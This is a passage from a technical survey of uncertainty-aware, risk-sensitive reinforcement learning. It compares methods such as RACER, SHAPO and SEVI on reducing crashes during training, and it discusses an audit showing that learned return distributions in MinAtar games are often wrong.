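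This agent can account for the risk of a crash that nobody has recorded, which a resampled ensemble cannot. It also doesn't stagnate completely, because mentors take over at random for short stretches and show it alternatives. The chance that a stretch starts at step *t* is t^(−1/3), or 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause an event with a short description.

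No computer can run this agent exactly, because it weighs every computable environment. The L it needs also grows exponentially with the length of the event's description. In addition, the agent is as cautious about good novelties as about bad ones. For example, "driving fast" has a short description, so if none of the mentors ever drove fast, an agent with a large enough L would never do so either, however safe the road.

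## Failures during training and the performance of the final policy

SOOPER protected a real race car throughout training, but it had to be given a safe policy first. An agent without one has to rely on its own estimates of uncertainty to avoid crashes while it learns. The argument for using these estimates assumes that real failures are harmful, that early failures come largely from the agent's ignorance, and that the estimates are available soon enough to change what the agent does.

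Failures during training clearly matter when a robot learns outside a simulator. Stachowicz and Levine built RACER for high-speed off-road driving, where a rollover can damage the car, interrupts learning and requires a person to set it upright. They therefore count failures throughout training.

### Crashes from ignorance and crashes by choice

A crash comes from ignorance only if the agent would have avoided it had it known the true return distribution. In the driving example, an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 would never drive fast if it knew that distribution, so all its crashes during training come from ignorance. An agent that maximises the mean return would drive fast even if it knew the distribution. It would crash about 500 times in 10,000 trips, and better estimates would not prevent those crashes.

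Stachowicz and Levine argue that epistemic uncertainty contributes more to catastrophic failures during training, and that aleatoric uncertainty dominates once the policy has settled. In an offline driving test by Löhr and colleagues, a CVaR agent needed a credal set to avoid a hazard missing from its dataset, which supports the first claim. But the agents in that test did not collect their own data, so it does not show how many crashes epistemic uncertainty causes in ordinary training.

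Uncertainty estimates can help prevent crashes during training in two ways. Before any crash, an agent can treat an action as dangerous because it has never tried it. It can also react more strongly to the first crash. For example, after one crash in twenty fast trips, a risk-neutral agent keeps driving fast, but an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 slows down.

### Why not train in a simulator?

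According to *SLAC* (2025), training in a simulator keeps a robot from damaging itself, but transferring the policy directly to the robot requires a very accurate simulator, which can take months to tune. *SLAC* uses a rough simulator only to learn reusable actions and facts such as which surfaces the robot can reach and which regions are unsafe. The robot then learns the task in the real world.

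Continuing to train on the real robot can also undo what the agent learned in simulation. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) reports more than 100 training runs with a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. It describes a "downward spiral" that begins when the value network, trained on simulated physics, overrates some actions on the real robot. The policy shifts towards those actions, which take the robot into situations where the value network is even less accurate.

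The remedy proposed by As and colleagues is to update the policy less often than the value network. If each update of the value network leaves a fraction q of its error, the error that reaches the policy after M updates is proportional to qᴹ. With q = 0.9, one update leaves 90% of the error and twenty leave 12%. They also keep simulated data in the replay buffer and change the policy in smaller steps. The full method improved the policy stably on all three robots without estimating uncertainty.

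*SLowRL* (2026) instead restricts training on a real four-legged robot to a small adjustment of the policy's weights and uses a recovery policy to prevent failures. Fine-tuning took 46.5% less time than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, with almost no safety violations. Simulation can therefore make the dangerous phase much shorter, but in both studies the robot still had to learn on hardware.

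Training in simulation can also leave an ensemble with little disagreement about situations that the simulator models incorrectly. Suppose fast driving has a crash rate of 5% in the simulator and 20% on the real road. After a million simulated trips, every member values fast driving at 5.2, so the ensemble shows no disagreement when the agent begins its first real trip. Hoel and colleagues suggest using epistemic uncertainty to find real situations that designers should add to the simulator. That could reveal situations the simulator lacks, but it would miss errors like this crash rate.

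### Why not raise the penalty?

A designer could instead increase the penalty for a crash. This has no effect before the first crash, because twenty safe trips give an average return of 6 whether a crash returns −10 or −100.

After the first crash, a large penalty can make the agent too cautious. If a crash returns −10, the agent's average for fast driving rises above 4 again once it has made nine fast trips in total, with only one crash. If a crash returns −100, it needs 54 trips. With a true crash rate of 1%, driving fast would still be better than driving slowly even at the higher penalty, with a mean of 4.94, but an agent that always takes the action with the higher average would never find this out.

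*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) demonstrates the problem on a small simulated island. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping into the water, which ended the episode with a penalty. The researchers mixed four layouts so that the agent could not memorise a route. A DQN learned low values for every square, safe or not, and spent its episodes moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. A second DQN, which also received the distance to the nearest water, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

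An agent usually isn't told how far it is from an unsafe state, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches one, and add the prediction to the agent's observations. This reduced safety violations during training and improved performance across simulated manipulation, driving and navigation tasks. The network learns from failures that have already happened, so it cannot prevent the first one.

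Penalising uncertainty instead of crashes still requires choosing a weight. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) multiplies the model's uncertainty by a weight κ and adds the result to the predicted cost. With κ at 0 or 0.1, the agents often broke the constraint, and with κ at 10 they failed to learn the task. Adjusting κ during training worked better. A simulated running robot then broke its speed limit in fewer than two of 100 training episodes. In a car-racing game, the method reduced violations but could not prevent them all.

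Large penalties also make rewards differ greatly in size, which Hoel and colleagues warn can disrupt the training of a neural network. Stachowicz and Levine raise the more basic objection that a larger penalty can make an agent avoid random outcomes, but avoiding unknown ones requires a risk measure that includes epistemic uncertainty.

### Why not accept the early crashes?

Agents also learn from crashes. The optimistic agent in the driving example needed about 23 of them to learn that a road with a 20% crash rate was not worth driving fast on. If the only consequence of a crash is losing 10 points, an agent with thousands of trips ahead can make them up.

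This is a good argument for a toy car that survives its crashes, but it would be weaker if crashes also made the final policy worse, as Stachowicz and Levine suspect. They suggest that a value network wastes some of its limited capacity on fitting rare and very bad outcomes. If so, an agent that crashes less often during training should also end up driving faster. Their experiments measure both how often the agent crashes during training and how fast it drives at the end.

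### How RACER works

RACER is an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate their value. This suits a car, whose speed and steering angle vary continuously. Each critic learns a return distribution, in the same form as C51, and computes its own temporal-difference targets. The agent pools the critics' distributions and adjusts the actor to raise the CVaR of the pooled distribution, normally at α = 0.1.

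Stachowicz and Levine show the critics' predictions in the moments before a simulated rollover. Only one critic had learned that a rollover was likely. The mean of the pooled distribution stayed high, but its CVaR fell sharply. This drop came too late to prevent the rollover in that episode. In another, the agent steered downhill, in the direction of the roll, and recovered.

An ensemble may fail to disagree about an action that it has never seen, so RACER also trains the critics to be unsure. The extra part of the loss uses the entropy of the return distributions:

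loss = error against the target + entropy for familiar actions − entropy for unfamiliar actions.

Training lowers the loss, so it narrows the return distributions of familiar actions and widens those of unfamiliar ones. With C51's 51 atoms between −10 and 10, a uniform distribution has a CVaR of about −9.2 at α = 0.1. The agent would avoid such an action even if the data contained no crashes.

Narrowing the distributions of familiar actions takes probability away from rare outcomes. If the entropy had the same weight as the error against the target, and nothing offset it, a critic would learn a crash probability of about 0.9% for fast driving instead of 5%. When the action limits have little effect on the actor's choice, actions count as both familiar and unfamiliar, and the other entropy term offsets the narrowing.

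These limits are the last part of the method. The car may at first drive only slowly, and the limit rises as the critics become confident about higher speeds. If the actor requests speed *a* and the limits are v⁻ and v⁺, the car receives

η tanh((a − μ)/η) + μ,

where μ is the midpoint between the limits and η is half the distance between them. With limits of 0 and 2 metres per second, a request for 1.2 hardly changes, but a request for 5 becomes just under 2. RACER adjusts the upper limit to increase the same pooled CVaR that the actor maximises. Speeds beyond the limit have wide return distributions, so the limit should rise only when the critics expect even the worst outcomes to improve.

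This gradual approach relies on the designers' knowledge that low speeds tend to be safe. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that some problems have no such safe region.

### Failures over 250,000 steps

The main comparison used two tasks, on flat and bumpy ground, with a simulated off-road car that failed if it rolled over. A third task used Cheetah, a simulated running robot that failed if it did not stay upright. A failure ended the episode. Each agent trained for 250,000 steps with five random seeds. The standard method was soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns only mean returns. One variant of SAC adds a penalty that adapts to the failure rate, and another uses a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance of staying safe and rejects risky actions.

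| Agent | Failures, flat | Failures, bumpy | Failures, Cheetah | Final speed, flat | Final speed, bumpy | Final speed, Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 363 | 152 | 5.87 | 4.23 | 7.67 |
| SAC with adaptive penalty | 273 | 315 | 80 | 5.93 | 4.24 | 7.45 |
| SAC with safety critic | 245 | 265 | 63 | 5.91 | 3.99 | 5.12 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 | 6.81 | 4.59 | 9.61 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 | 6.10 | 4.60 | 9.49 |
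| RACER without action limits | 108 | 152 | 26 | 6.92 | 4.67 | 9.35 |

With the car, RACER had 76% fewer failures than SAC on flat ground and 72% fewer on bumpy ground. It had 93% fewer on the Cheetah task, and its final policies were faster than SAC's throughout. On flat ground, the car rolled over about once every 870 steps with SAC and about once every 3,600 with RACER. The adaptive penalty barely helped the car, which is further evidence against relying on penalties alone.

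Adding epistemic uncertainty to RACER reduced failures from 122 to 69 on flat ground and from 165 to 100 on bumpy ground. Both differences are more than four times their standard error. The fall from 23 to 11 with Cheetah is only 1.2 times its standard error, so it may be chance. Action limits made a similar difference on all three tasks. These results support the premise about ignorance, but even without the epistemic part, RACER had fewer than half as many failures as SAC, so much of the improvement must come from CVaR and the action limits. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the ensemble from that of the entropy term.

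The evidence that crashes make the final policy worse is mixed. RACER crashed less than SAC and ended up faster, as Stachowicz and Levine expected. But RACER without action limits crashed more often on flat and bumpy ground than the full version, and still ended up at least as fast. Removing epistemic uncertainty from RACER added 65 rollovers on bumpy ground but did not change the final speed. SAC's lower speed may have more to do with how it learns values than with how often it crashed, because its squared error gives a rare, very bad return a large influence on the estimated mean.

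Results for two other methods show why failures and final performance should be considered together. An agent that modelled returns as a normal distribution had only 14 failures with Cheetah, but its final speed was 0.03, so it had hardly learned to move. MPPI, which plans ahead with a learned model, had about one failure with Cheetah, fewer than RACER. The paper reports identical speeds and standard deviations for both MPPI and RACER on that task, which may be a copying error. On flat and bumpy ground, MPPI had far more failures than RACER, although those totals are extrapolations from 25,000 steps.

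A policy trained at α = 0.1 was faster than a risk-neutral one and crashed much less often, but speed fell sharply at α = 0.05 or below.

### Two crashes instead of four

Stachowicz and Levine also trained a real one-tenth-scale car on an outdoor figure-eight course. RACER had two failures during training, compared with four for FastRLAP, an earlier system built on SAC. None of RACER's failures happened above 2 metres per second, compared with two of FastRLAP's. RACER's final lap time was 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.9 for FastRLAP, and its average speed was 3.32 metres per second, compared with 2.92.

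Six failures are too few to support a conclusion about safety. If both systems were equally likely to cause each failure, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur about 69% of the time. The test does show that RACER can learn on real hardware, and its early failures happened at low speed, as expected from its action limits.

### Counting collisions after training

Hoel and colleagues trained Ensemble Quantile Networks in simulation and counted collisions only after training. The agent drove a 12-metre truck towards an intersection where buildings blocked its view. Other drivers ignored the truck, which made collisions more common than usual. After 3 million training steps, they tested each agent on the same 1,000 episodes, and they repeated the training with five seeds.

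With little traffic, an IQN agent that maximised its mean return collided in 10.8% of episodes and took 15.8 seconds to cross. An IQN agent that used CVaR over the worst half of outcomes collided in 0.1% but took 24.0 seconds. It slowed down before the blocked area so that it could still stop if a car appeared.

In an episode where the risk-neutral agent crashed, its learned return distribution included a small probability of a collision. It drove fast anyway because the rewards made speed worth the risk. A safe crossing gave a reward of 10 and a collision gave −10, and both shrank in size by 5% with every second of delay. At the average crossing times, the fast policy has a mean return of roughly 3.5 and the careful one about 2.9. More training would not have prevented these collisions, because the agent was already doing what its objective rewarded.

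The truck also learned to cross in dense traffic, where the researchers tested the combined agent with and without the uncertainty thresholds that trigger its backup policy:

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| IQN, mean return | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| IQN, worst half of outcomes | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| IQN, worst tenth of outcomes | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Combined agent, no thresholds | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
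| Combined agent, aleatoric threshold 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Combined agent, aleatoric threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Combined agent, aleatoric threshold 1.5 and epistemic threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The last two rows give the strongest reason here to estimate both uncertainties. The agent could eliminate the remaining collisions by tightening its aleatoric threshold, which added 24 seconds to the crossing, or by adding an epistemic threshold, which added less than two seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were so rare in training that the ensemble members' estimates for them still differed.

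A more direct test of epistemic uncertainty changed the speed of the other cars. No car had exceeded 15 metres per second in training, but in the test some drove at up to 25. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions rose significantly as the cars got faster. With a strict threshold, collisions stayed close to zero, but the truck detected that the situation was unfamiliar and, unable to learn about it, more often waited until the episode timed out after 100 seconds.

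We cannot tell from these results how many collisions occurred during training. The IQN agents chose every action at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 5% over 500,000 steps. The combined agent explored in the same way as Bootstrapped DQN and used its thresholds only after training. A designer can adjust these thresholds then, but must train again to change α. A risk-neutral agent learns the distribution of returns it would get if it kept acting in a risk-neutral way, so applying CVaR to that distribution afterwards can lead to poor decisions.

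### Adjusting a safety filter

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the response to uncertainty gradual, whereas a threshold either leaves the agent in control or replaces it. Five value networks with prior functions learn quantiles, and the policy maximises their average CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes. A separate filter then finds the action closest to the policy's choice that keeps the car far enough from other vehicles and the edge of the road. The filter allows smaller margins when uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and requires larger ones above it.

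During training at simulated intersections, the method had the lowest violation rate of those compared, over three runs. In tests after training, its better version committed violations such as collisions in 4.5% of episodes, compared with 21.1% for SAC. It also drove more slowly, at 7.3 metres per second compared with 8.5 for SAC. Another method, which handed control to a recovery policy at a fixed threshold, got stuck in 42% of episodes.

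Part of the improvement over SAC probably comes from the filter, which would help even without uncertainty estimates. The five networks also share their targets, so their disagreement can miss uncertainty about later steps.

### Pessimism in the policy update

RACER estimates uncertainty in its critics. Mani and colleagues apply pessimism to the actor instead, in a method called Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization (SHAPO). Many algorithms improve a policy by computing a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its weights raises the estimated return fastest. SHAPO adds a step before the update:

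1. It computes the gradient at the current policy.
2. It moves the weights a short way in the direction that makes the policy worse.
3. It computes a new gradient there.
4. It returns to the original weights and updates them with the new gradient.

The parameter δ limits how much the policy can change in the second step. SHAPO measures this change in the action probabilities rather than in the weights.

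The link to epistemic uncertainty comes from a statistical approximation. Suppose the agent's belief about the right weights follows a bell curve that narrows as its number of independent observations, *n*, grows. Mani and colleagues prove that, under a linear approximation, the second step finds the most plausible weights among those whose performance falls in the worst fraction α of that belief. The required limit is

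δ = z²/(2n),

where z is the α-quantile of a standard normal distribution.

The new gradient gives more weight to rare actions that turned out badly and less to rare actions that turned out well. In a simple case with δ = 0.005, an action three standard deviations from the policy's usual choice has about 30% more influence than normal if it was bad and 24% less if it was good. At δ = 0.0001, the setting that most often worked best in the experiments, the bad action has only about 4% more influence. SHAPO can increase how much the policy learns from a crash, but only after one has happened.

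The researchers added SHAPO to existing safe-learning algorithms and tested it on four simulated tasks, with five seeds each. In two tasks, agents trained for 10 million steps to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In the other two, a four-legged robot (Ant) and a two-legged one (Walker2d) trained for 5 million steps to run without falling. The paper plots cumulative failures and shows improvements in safety, performance or both on every task. SHAPO also made the worst episodes safer. The researchers tuned SHAPO's settings for these tasks but ran the original algorithms with settings that others had already optimised, which may have slightly favoured SHAPO.

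Removing parts of SHAPO showed that its change to the actor matters most. Adjusting only the critic in a similar way did not make exploration safer and sometimes increased costs, because a critic's squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Adjusting only the actor improved safety markedly, and adjusting both gave the best results. Measuring the change in action probabilities also worked better than measuring the distance between weights.

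Another test used PPO without any explicit cost for falling. SHAPO still reduced falls for Ant and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, so the agent loses later rewards. It made little difference for HalfCheetah, which has no failure that ends an episode. RACER's Cheetah task used the same simulated robot but added such a failure, so the two results are compatible.

It is less clear that SHAPO works by responding to ignorance. If δ stays fixed at 0.0001 and every step counts as an independent observation, the formula gives an α of about 33% after 1,000 steps, 8% after 10,000 and less than 0.001% after 100,000. The agent therefore becomes more pessimistic as it learns, although its ignorance is greatest at the start. Mani and colleagues argue in defense of this schedule that strong early pessimism could suppress exploration, and they note that consecutive steps are not independent. They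 also tried the opposite schedule, which holds α constant and reduces δ as data accumulate, and both schedules beat the original algorithm.

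## Whether the learned uncertainty matches real risk

An agent can crash less often even if its uncertainty estimates are wrong. SHAPO, for example, reduced falls even though it made agents more pessimistic as they learned more. To check the estimates, researchers have to compare them with how much the agent has learned and with what happens after it acts.

### What a good estimate should do

Charpentier and colleagues set out four requirements:

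- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in the same environment.
- During training, an agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty should learn from fewer steps than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
- After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
- After training, an agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty should also cope better with changed environments.

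An agent that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty draws one possible return for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose it has learned that fast driving has a crash rate of 20% and a mean return of 2.8. It still draws a return of 6 for fast driving on 80% of trips, which beats the 4 from slow driving, so it keeps driving fast on those trips no matter how much experience it gains. An agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling, draws a possible mean return for each action instead. With enough experience, its draws for fast driving settle near 2.8 and it drives slowly.

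The researchers added four methods for estimating uncertainty to a DQN: dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning and an evidential network. In deep kernel learning, uncertainty grows with the distance between the network's features for a state and a set of learned reference points. The evidential network estimates how densely the training data cover a state and treats that density as the amount of evidence behind its prediction. The agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-link arm and land a spacecraft, with five seeds each.

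Epistemic uncertainty fell during training only for the evidential network. For the other methods, it rose or never settled. For every method that estimates both kinds of uncertainty (deep kernel learning does not), sampling from epistemic uncertainty worked much better than sampling from aleatoric uncertainty. Sampling from epistemic uncertainty also led to fewer failures on the cart and spacecraft tasks, where each finished episode meant a failure and a restart.

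Charpentier and colleagues tested unfamiliar settings by replacing the agent's observations with random noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected the noise reliably, but dropout and the ensemble did poorly. The ensemble had 80 networks but, as described, no prior functions to make them differ where there are no data. The two successful methods also have a theoretical guarantee, but only for inputs extremely far from the training data, so it may not cover an icy road that looks much like a dry one. Disturbed actions were the hardest disturbance to detect, and none of the four methods has a guarantee for them.

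These requirements cover which way an estimate should move and how it should help the agent, but not its size, so an agent could meet all of them with estimates ten times too large. They also don't involve comparing the aleatoric estimate with the environment's real randomness.

### Restarting the game 2,000 times

Researchers can return a simulator to exactly the same state as often as they like. In July 2026, Prasad used this to compare learned return distributions with real ones in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

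The audit looks for states where a cautious agent and a mean-maximising agent might choose differently. For the two actions with the highest estimated means, it computes an excess gap:

excess gap = Wasserstein distance between the return distributions − difference between their means

In the driving example, 95% of fast trips return 2 more than a slow trip and 5% return 14 less. The Wasserstein distance is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 14 = 2.6 and the means differ by 1.2, so the excess gap is 2.6 − 1.2 = 1.4. If every fast trip returned 2 more than a slow trip, the distance and the difference in means would both be 2 and the gap would be zero. Fast driving would then be better at every quantile, so even the most cautious agent would choose it. A positive gap means that neither action is better at every quantile, so the choice may depend on the agent's attitude to risk. A positive gap between two learned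 distributions therefore means that the actions involve a trade-off in risk according to what the agent has learned.

Prasad collected 2,000 states from each trained agent's play, ranked them by the size of the claimed gap, and audited 49 spread across the ranking. From each audited state, Prasad simulated 2,000 runs for each of the two actions. Each run began with that action, and the agent then followed its usual policy, without exploration, until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed.

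A trade-off counted as confirmed if the gap measured in the rollouts was clearly larger than the gap between two halves of the runs for a single action, since those halves can differ only by chance. A claim counted as refuted if the learned gap was larger than the measured gap could plausibly be, at 95% confidence.

Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results. Copying a game also copies its random number generator, so in the first version every run replayed the same future and all claimed risk looked false. The second version used only 200 runs per action. At that sample size, the measured gap between two samples from the same distribution averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 one time in twenty. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, noise alone therefore made two thirds of the claims appear confirmed.

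### Most of the strongest claims were false

The final audit covered 33 training runs, with five seeds per game for QR-DQN and three each for C51 and IQN. The rollouts refuted these shares of the strongest claims, meaning those in the top 2% of each agent's ranking:

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

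The audits did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 735 states checked for QR-DQN or the 882 for the other two agents. Refutations were much rarer lower in the ranking, partly because a claim of a small trade-off is hard to disprove.

Some of the false claims are easy to recognise. In one Breakout state, the player had already lost the ball and all 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the network still predicted two wide, crossing distributions with an excess gap of 0.44. About a fifth of the strongest Breakout claims came from hopeless positions like this.

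The false spread seems to come from the training process. In Breakout, the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4 between 500,000 and 3 million steps, but the refutation rate barely changed, from 81% to 83%. When Prasad checked the same states with agents trained from other seeds, those agents typically reproduced only about 4% of a claimed gap. All three algorithms learn from temporal-difference targets that change along with the policy, so these changing targets are a more likely cause than any one way of representing a distribution. Quantile learning can settle on the wrong distribution even with a fixed policy, but C51 does not learn quantiles and had the same problem.

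### A corridor with known gambles

An audit might never confirm anything because it can't detect real risk. To check for this, Prasad built a ten-step corridor where the right answers were known. At each step, the agent could take a certain reward of 0.5 or gamble on a fair coin flip that would add *g* to that reward or subtract *g* from it. The observation showed *g*, which ranged from 0 to 2, for every step. Both choices had the same mean reward, so when *g* was above 0, they differed only in risk.

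The same QR-DQN method did very well here. The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and in the other four *g* was 0, so there was no trade-off to confirm. The learned and measured gaps correlated at 0.92, and the action with the higher learned CVaR was the safer one at least 99% of the time. In a version with *g* as small as 0.05, the audit still confirmed 96–100% of the real gambles.

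QR-DQN can therefore learn risk accurately when the risk is real and visible. But the corridor was an unusually easy case, with ten steps, a fair coin and the size of every gamble visible, whereas crashes are rarer and harder to anticipate.

### Following the advice

Prasad also tested whether a cautious agent would benefit from its learned distributions. At the most strongly flagged states, the test compared the action with the higher learned CVaR, at α = 0.1, with the action that had the higher learned mean. It included only states where the rollouts showed clearly which action was safer:

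| QR-DQN | States | CVaR picked the safer action | Mean picked the safer action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

The CVaR advice was useful in Breakout, but in Seaquest an agent would have done better by doing the opposite. Each percentage is based on about 30 states, so the exact figures are uncertain. For C51, the mean was the better guide in all three games. Prasad found no rule for deciding in advance whether to trust the advice.

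These results partly reflect errors in the learned means. If one action is at least as good as another at every quantile, its mean and CVaR are both at least as high. The rollouts showed no clear trade-offs between mean and CVaR in these games, so accurate means should usually have identified the safer action. In Breakout, the learned means did so less than half the time.

### Three repairs that did not work

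The first attempted fix was to train five QR-DQN networks on a shared replay buffer and average their quantiles, as Clements and colleagues do. This removed some of the false spread but left much of it. The refutation rate for the strongest claims fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Eight Breakout states now had a confirmed trade-off, and the other games still had none.

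Training an agent to maximise CVaR at α = 0.25 did not help either. The agent learned to play well, but 88–98% of its strongest predictions proved false in rollouts.

Prasad then tried recalibration, using one set of states to learn a rule for converting claimed gaps into measured ones and testing it on another set. In the corridor, this removed every false claim and kept nearly all the true ones. In the MinAtar games, the only rule that reduced refutations shrank the strongest claims to 12–22% of their size, and no real trade-off remained. Prasad concludes that rescaling cannot fix the learned spread because it contains no usable information about the true risk.

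### What these games could not show

The games do not fully support that conclusion. Confirmations depend only on the rollouts, so their absence means that the two best actions almost never differed detectably in the shape of their risk. If nearly every real gap is close to zero, shrinking the claimed gaps towards zero is correct. The near-zero correlation between learned and measured gaps in these games is also weak evidence, because the measured gaps were almost entirely noise.

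The refutations are sound, since the networks predicted differences in risk that did not exist. Prasad found the same in full-scale Atari Breakout, where rollouts refuted all 14 of the strongest predictions from a publicly available QR-DQN. In Seaquest, they refuted only two of 14. Both agents trained without random "sticky" actions, so this test provides little evidence of how well they would have learned real randomness.

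The audit is also better at finding imaginary dangers than overlooked ones. After twenty safe trips, an agent learns a gap of zero between fast and slow driving, so there is no predicted difference for rollouts to disprove. Rollouts could still reveal the real gap of 1.4, but the MinAtar games had too few real trade-offs to show how often agents miss them.

Greedy play may explain why. A trained agent that always takes its best action seldom reaches a state where one of its top two actions is very risky, while one that is still exploring may reach many. The audit did not count failures during training or test agents that penalise ensemble disagreement.

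### Do the crash reductions still stand?

The crash reductions reported earlier still hold after the audit, because RACER's and SENTINEL's lower failure counts record how the agents behaved, whether or not their learned distributions were accurate. Driving is also more like the corridor than MinAtar, because speed strongly affects the risk of a crash. Hoel and colleagues' truck could hardly have learned to slow down before a blocked view if its return distributions had been unrelated to the danger.

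The audit weakens the usual explanation for these results. A lower crash count does not show that an agent learned the right crash probability, and a CVaR that worked on one road may lead to bad decisions elsewhere, as it did in Seaquest.

A spread that misstates aleatoric risk might still be useful as a warning that a state is unfamiliar, though this is an inference that Prasad did not test. In its favour, an untrained network's quantiles are often far apart, and RACER is designed to widen its distributions for unfamiliar actions. But the incorrect risk estimates in MinAtar occurred in states the agents reached in their own play, and the largest ones grew during training, when a measure of ignorance should have shrunk.

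Disagreement between networks looks more promising than the spread of any single network's predictions, because the false predictions varied so much from seed to seed. Two studies have tested how well disagreement tracks real errors in world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next in an environment.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error was 0.90, so disagreement was a very good indicator of where the model was most likely to be wrong. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, when about 68% should have.

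Part of the cause is similar to the problem with shared temporal-difference targets. The program feeds the average prediction back to all five members at every step, so their predictions never diverge as errors build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The members also have 89% of their parameters in common, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The study covered one robot and one data set and did not involve training a policy.

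*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error in situations typical of a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 in situations typical of random behaviour. An agent early in training behaves almost randomly, so disagreement is a poor warning of error at the stage when the agent most needs one.

The effect of a wrongly scaled uncertainty estimate depends on how the agent uses it. An agent that asks for help on its most uncertain tenth of steps only needs the estimate to rank steps correctly. SOOPER adds a multiple of the disagreement to its predicted cost, so the size of the disagreement must also be right. A designer can correct a constant scale error by changing the multiplier, but in the robot model the necessary correction grew from 6.6 for one step to 42 for 368 steps.

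### Evidential networks

Evidential learning is one proposed repair. In the version used for regression, a single network outputs four numbers: a predicted mean *m*, and ν, α and β, which describe how uncertain the mean and variance are. (This α is unrelated to the level of CVaR.) The two uncertainties are

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)
epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

Here ν acts as a count of observations. For fast driving, an aleatoric variance of 12.16 and a ν of 20 give an epistemic standard deviation of 0.78, the same value that resampling twenty trips gives. But if the network has seen only safe trips and learns an aleatoric variance of zero, the epistemic variance is zero too.

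Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested this approach on failures during training. Their safety critic predicts the chance of a future violation and its own epistemic uncertainty about that prediction. If either is above a threshold, a backup policy trained on human demonstrations takes over. Two tasks were simulated, and in the third a real robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector without hitting the circuit board or pushing too hard. The researchers counted unsafe events over the whole of training:

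| Task | Unsafe events, risk threshold only | Unsafe events, both thresholds | Final success, risk threshold only | Final success, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack | 234 | 154 | 77% | 81% |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 360 | 310 | 63% | 67% |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 32 | 15 | 66% | 83% |

The USB result comes from three sessions of three hours for each method, and the difference is more than four times its standard error. It shows an epistemic estimate preventing failures on real hardware while the robot learned, which is evidence the MinAtar audit lacks. However, a lower risk threshold might have prevented some of the same failures, and the critic had already learned from recorded failures before the robot began.

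Shithil and Liu also compared the evidential critic with an ensemble on unfamiliar USB trials. The ensemble separated familiar from unfamiliar cases almost as well, scoring 0.89 against the critic's 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.09 for the critic. The ensemble was again much better at ranking cases by uncertainty than at estimating how large the uncertainty was. Shithil and Liu did not test the ensemble as the trigger for the backup policy, so it is unknown whether better calibration would have prevented more failures.

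There are theoretical reasons to doubt evidential estimates of uncertainty. Suppose one network assigns all its probability to a crash rate of 10%, and another splits it equally between 5% and 15%. Both give the next trip a 10% chance of a crash. Many evidential methods score only that combined prediction, so the data cannot distinguish the two networks, and an extra penalty chosen by the designer determines the reported uncertainty. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analysed a wide range of these methods in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* and concluded that they do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The estimates can rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar, but their numerical values have no reliable meaning.

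*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which introduced the version with four outputs, states that uncertainty is not guaranteed to be high far from the training data, although it usually rose there in experiments. The evidential network that performed well in Charpentier and colleagues' experiments has such a guarantee because it measures the density of the data directly.

### Conformal calibration

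Conformal prediction corrects a model's prediction intervals after training. The researcher holds out some data, measures how far the model's predictions are from the results, and widens the intervals until they would have covered the desired share of those results. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that future cases resemble the held-out data.

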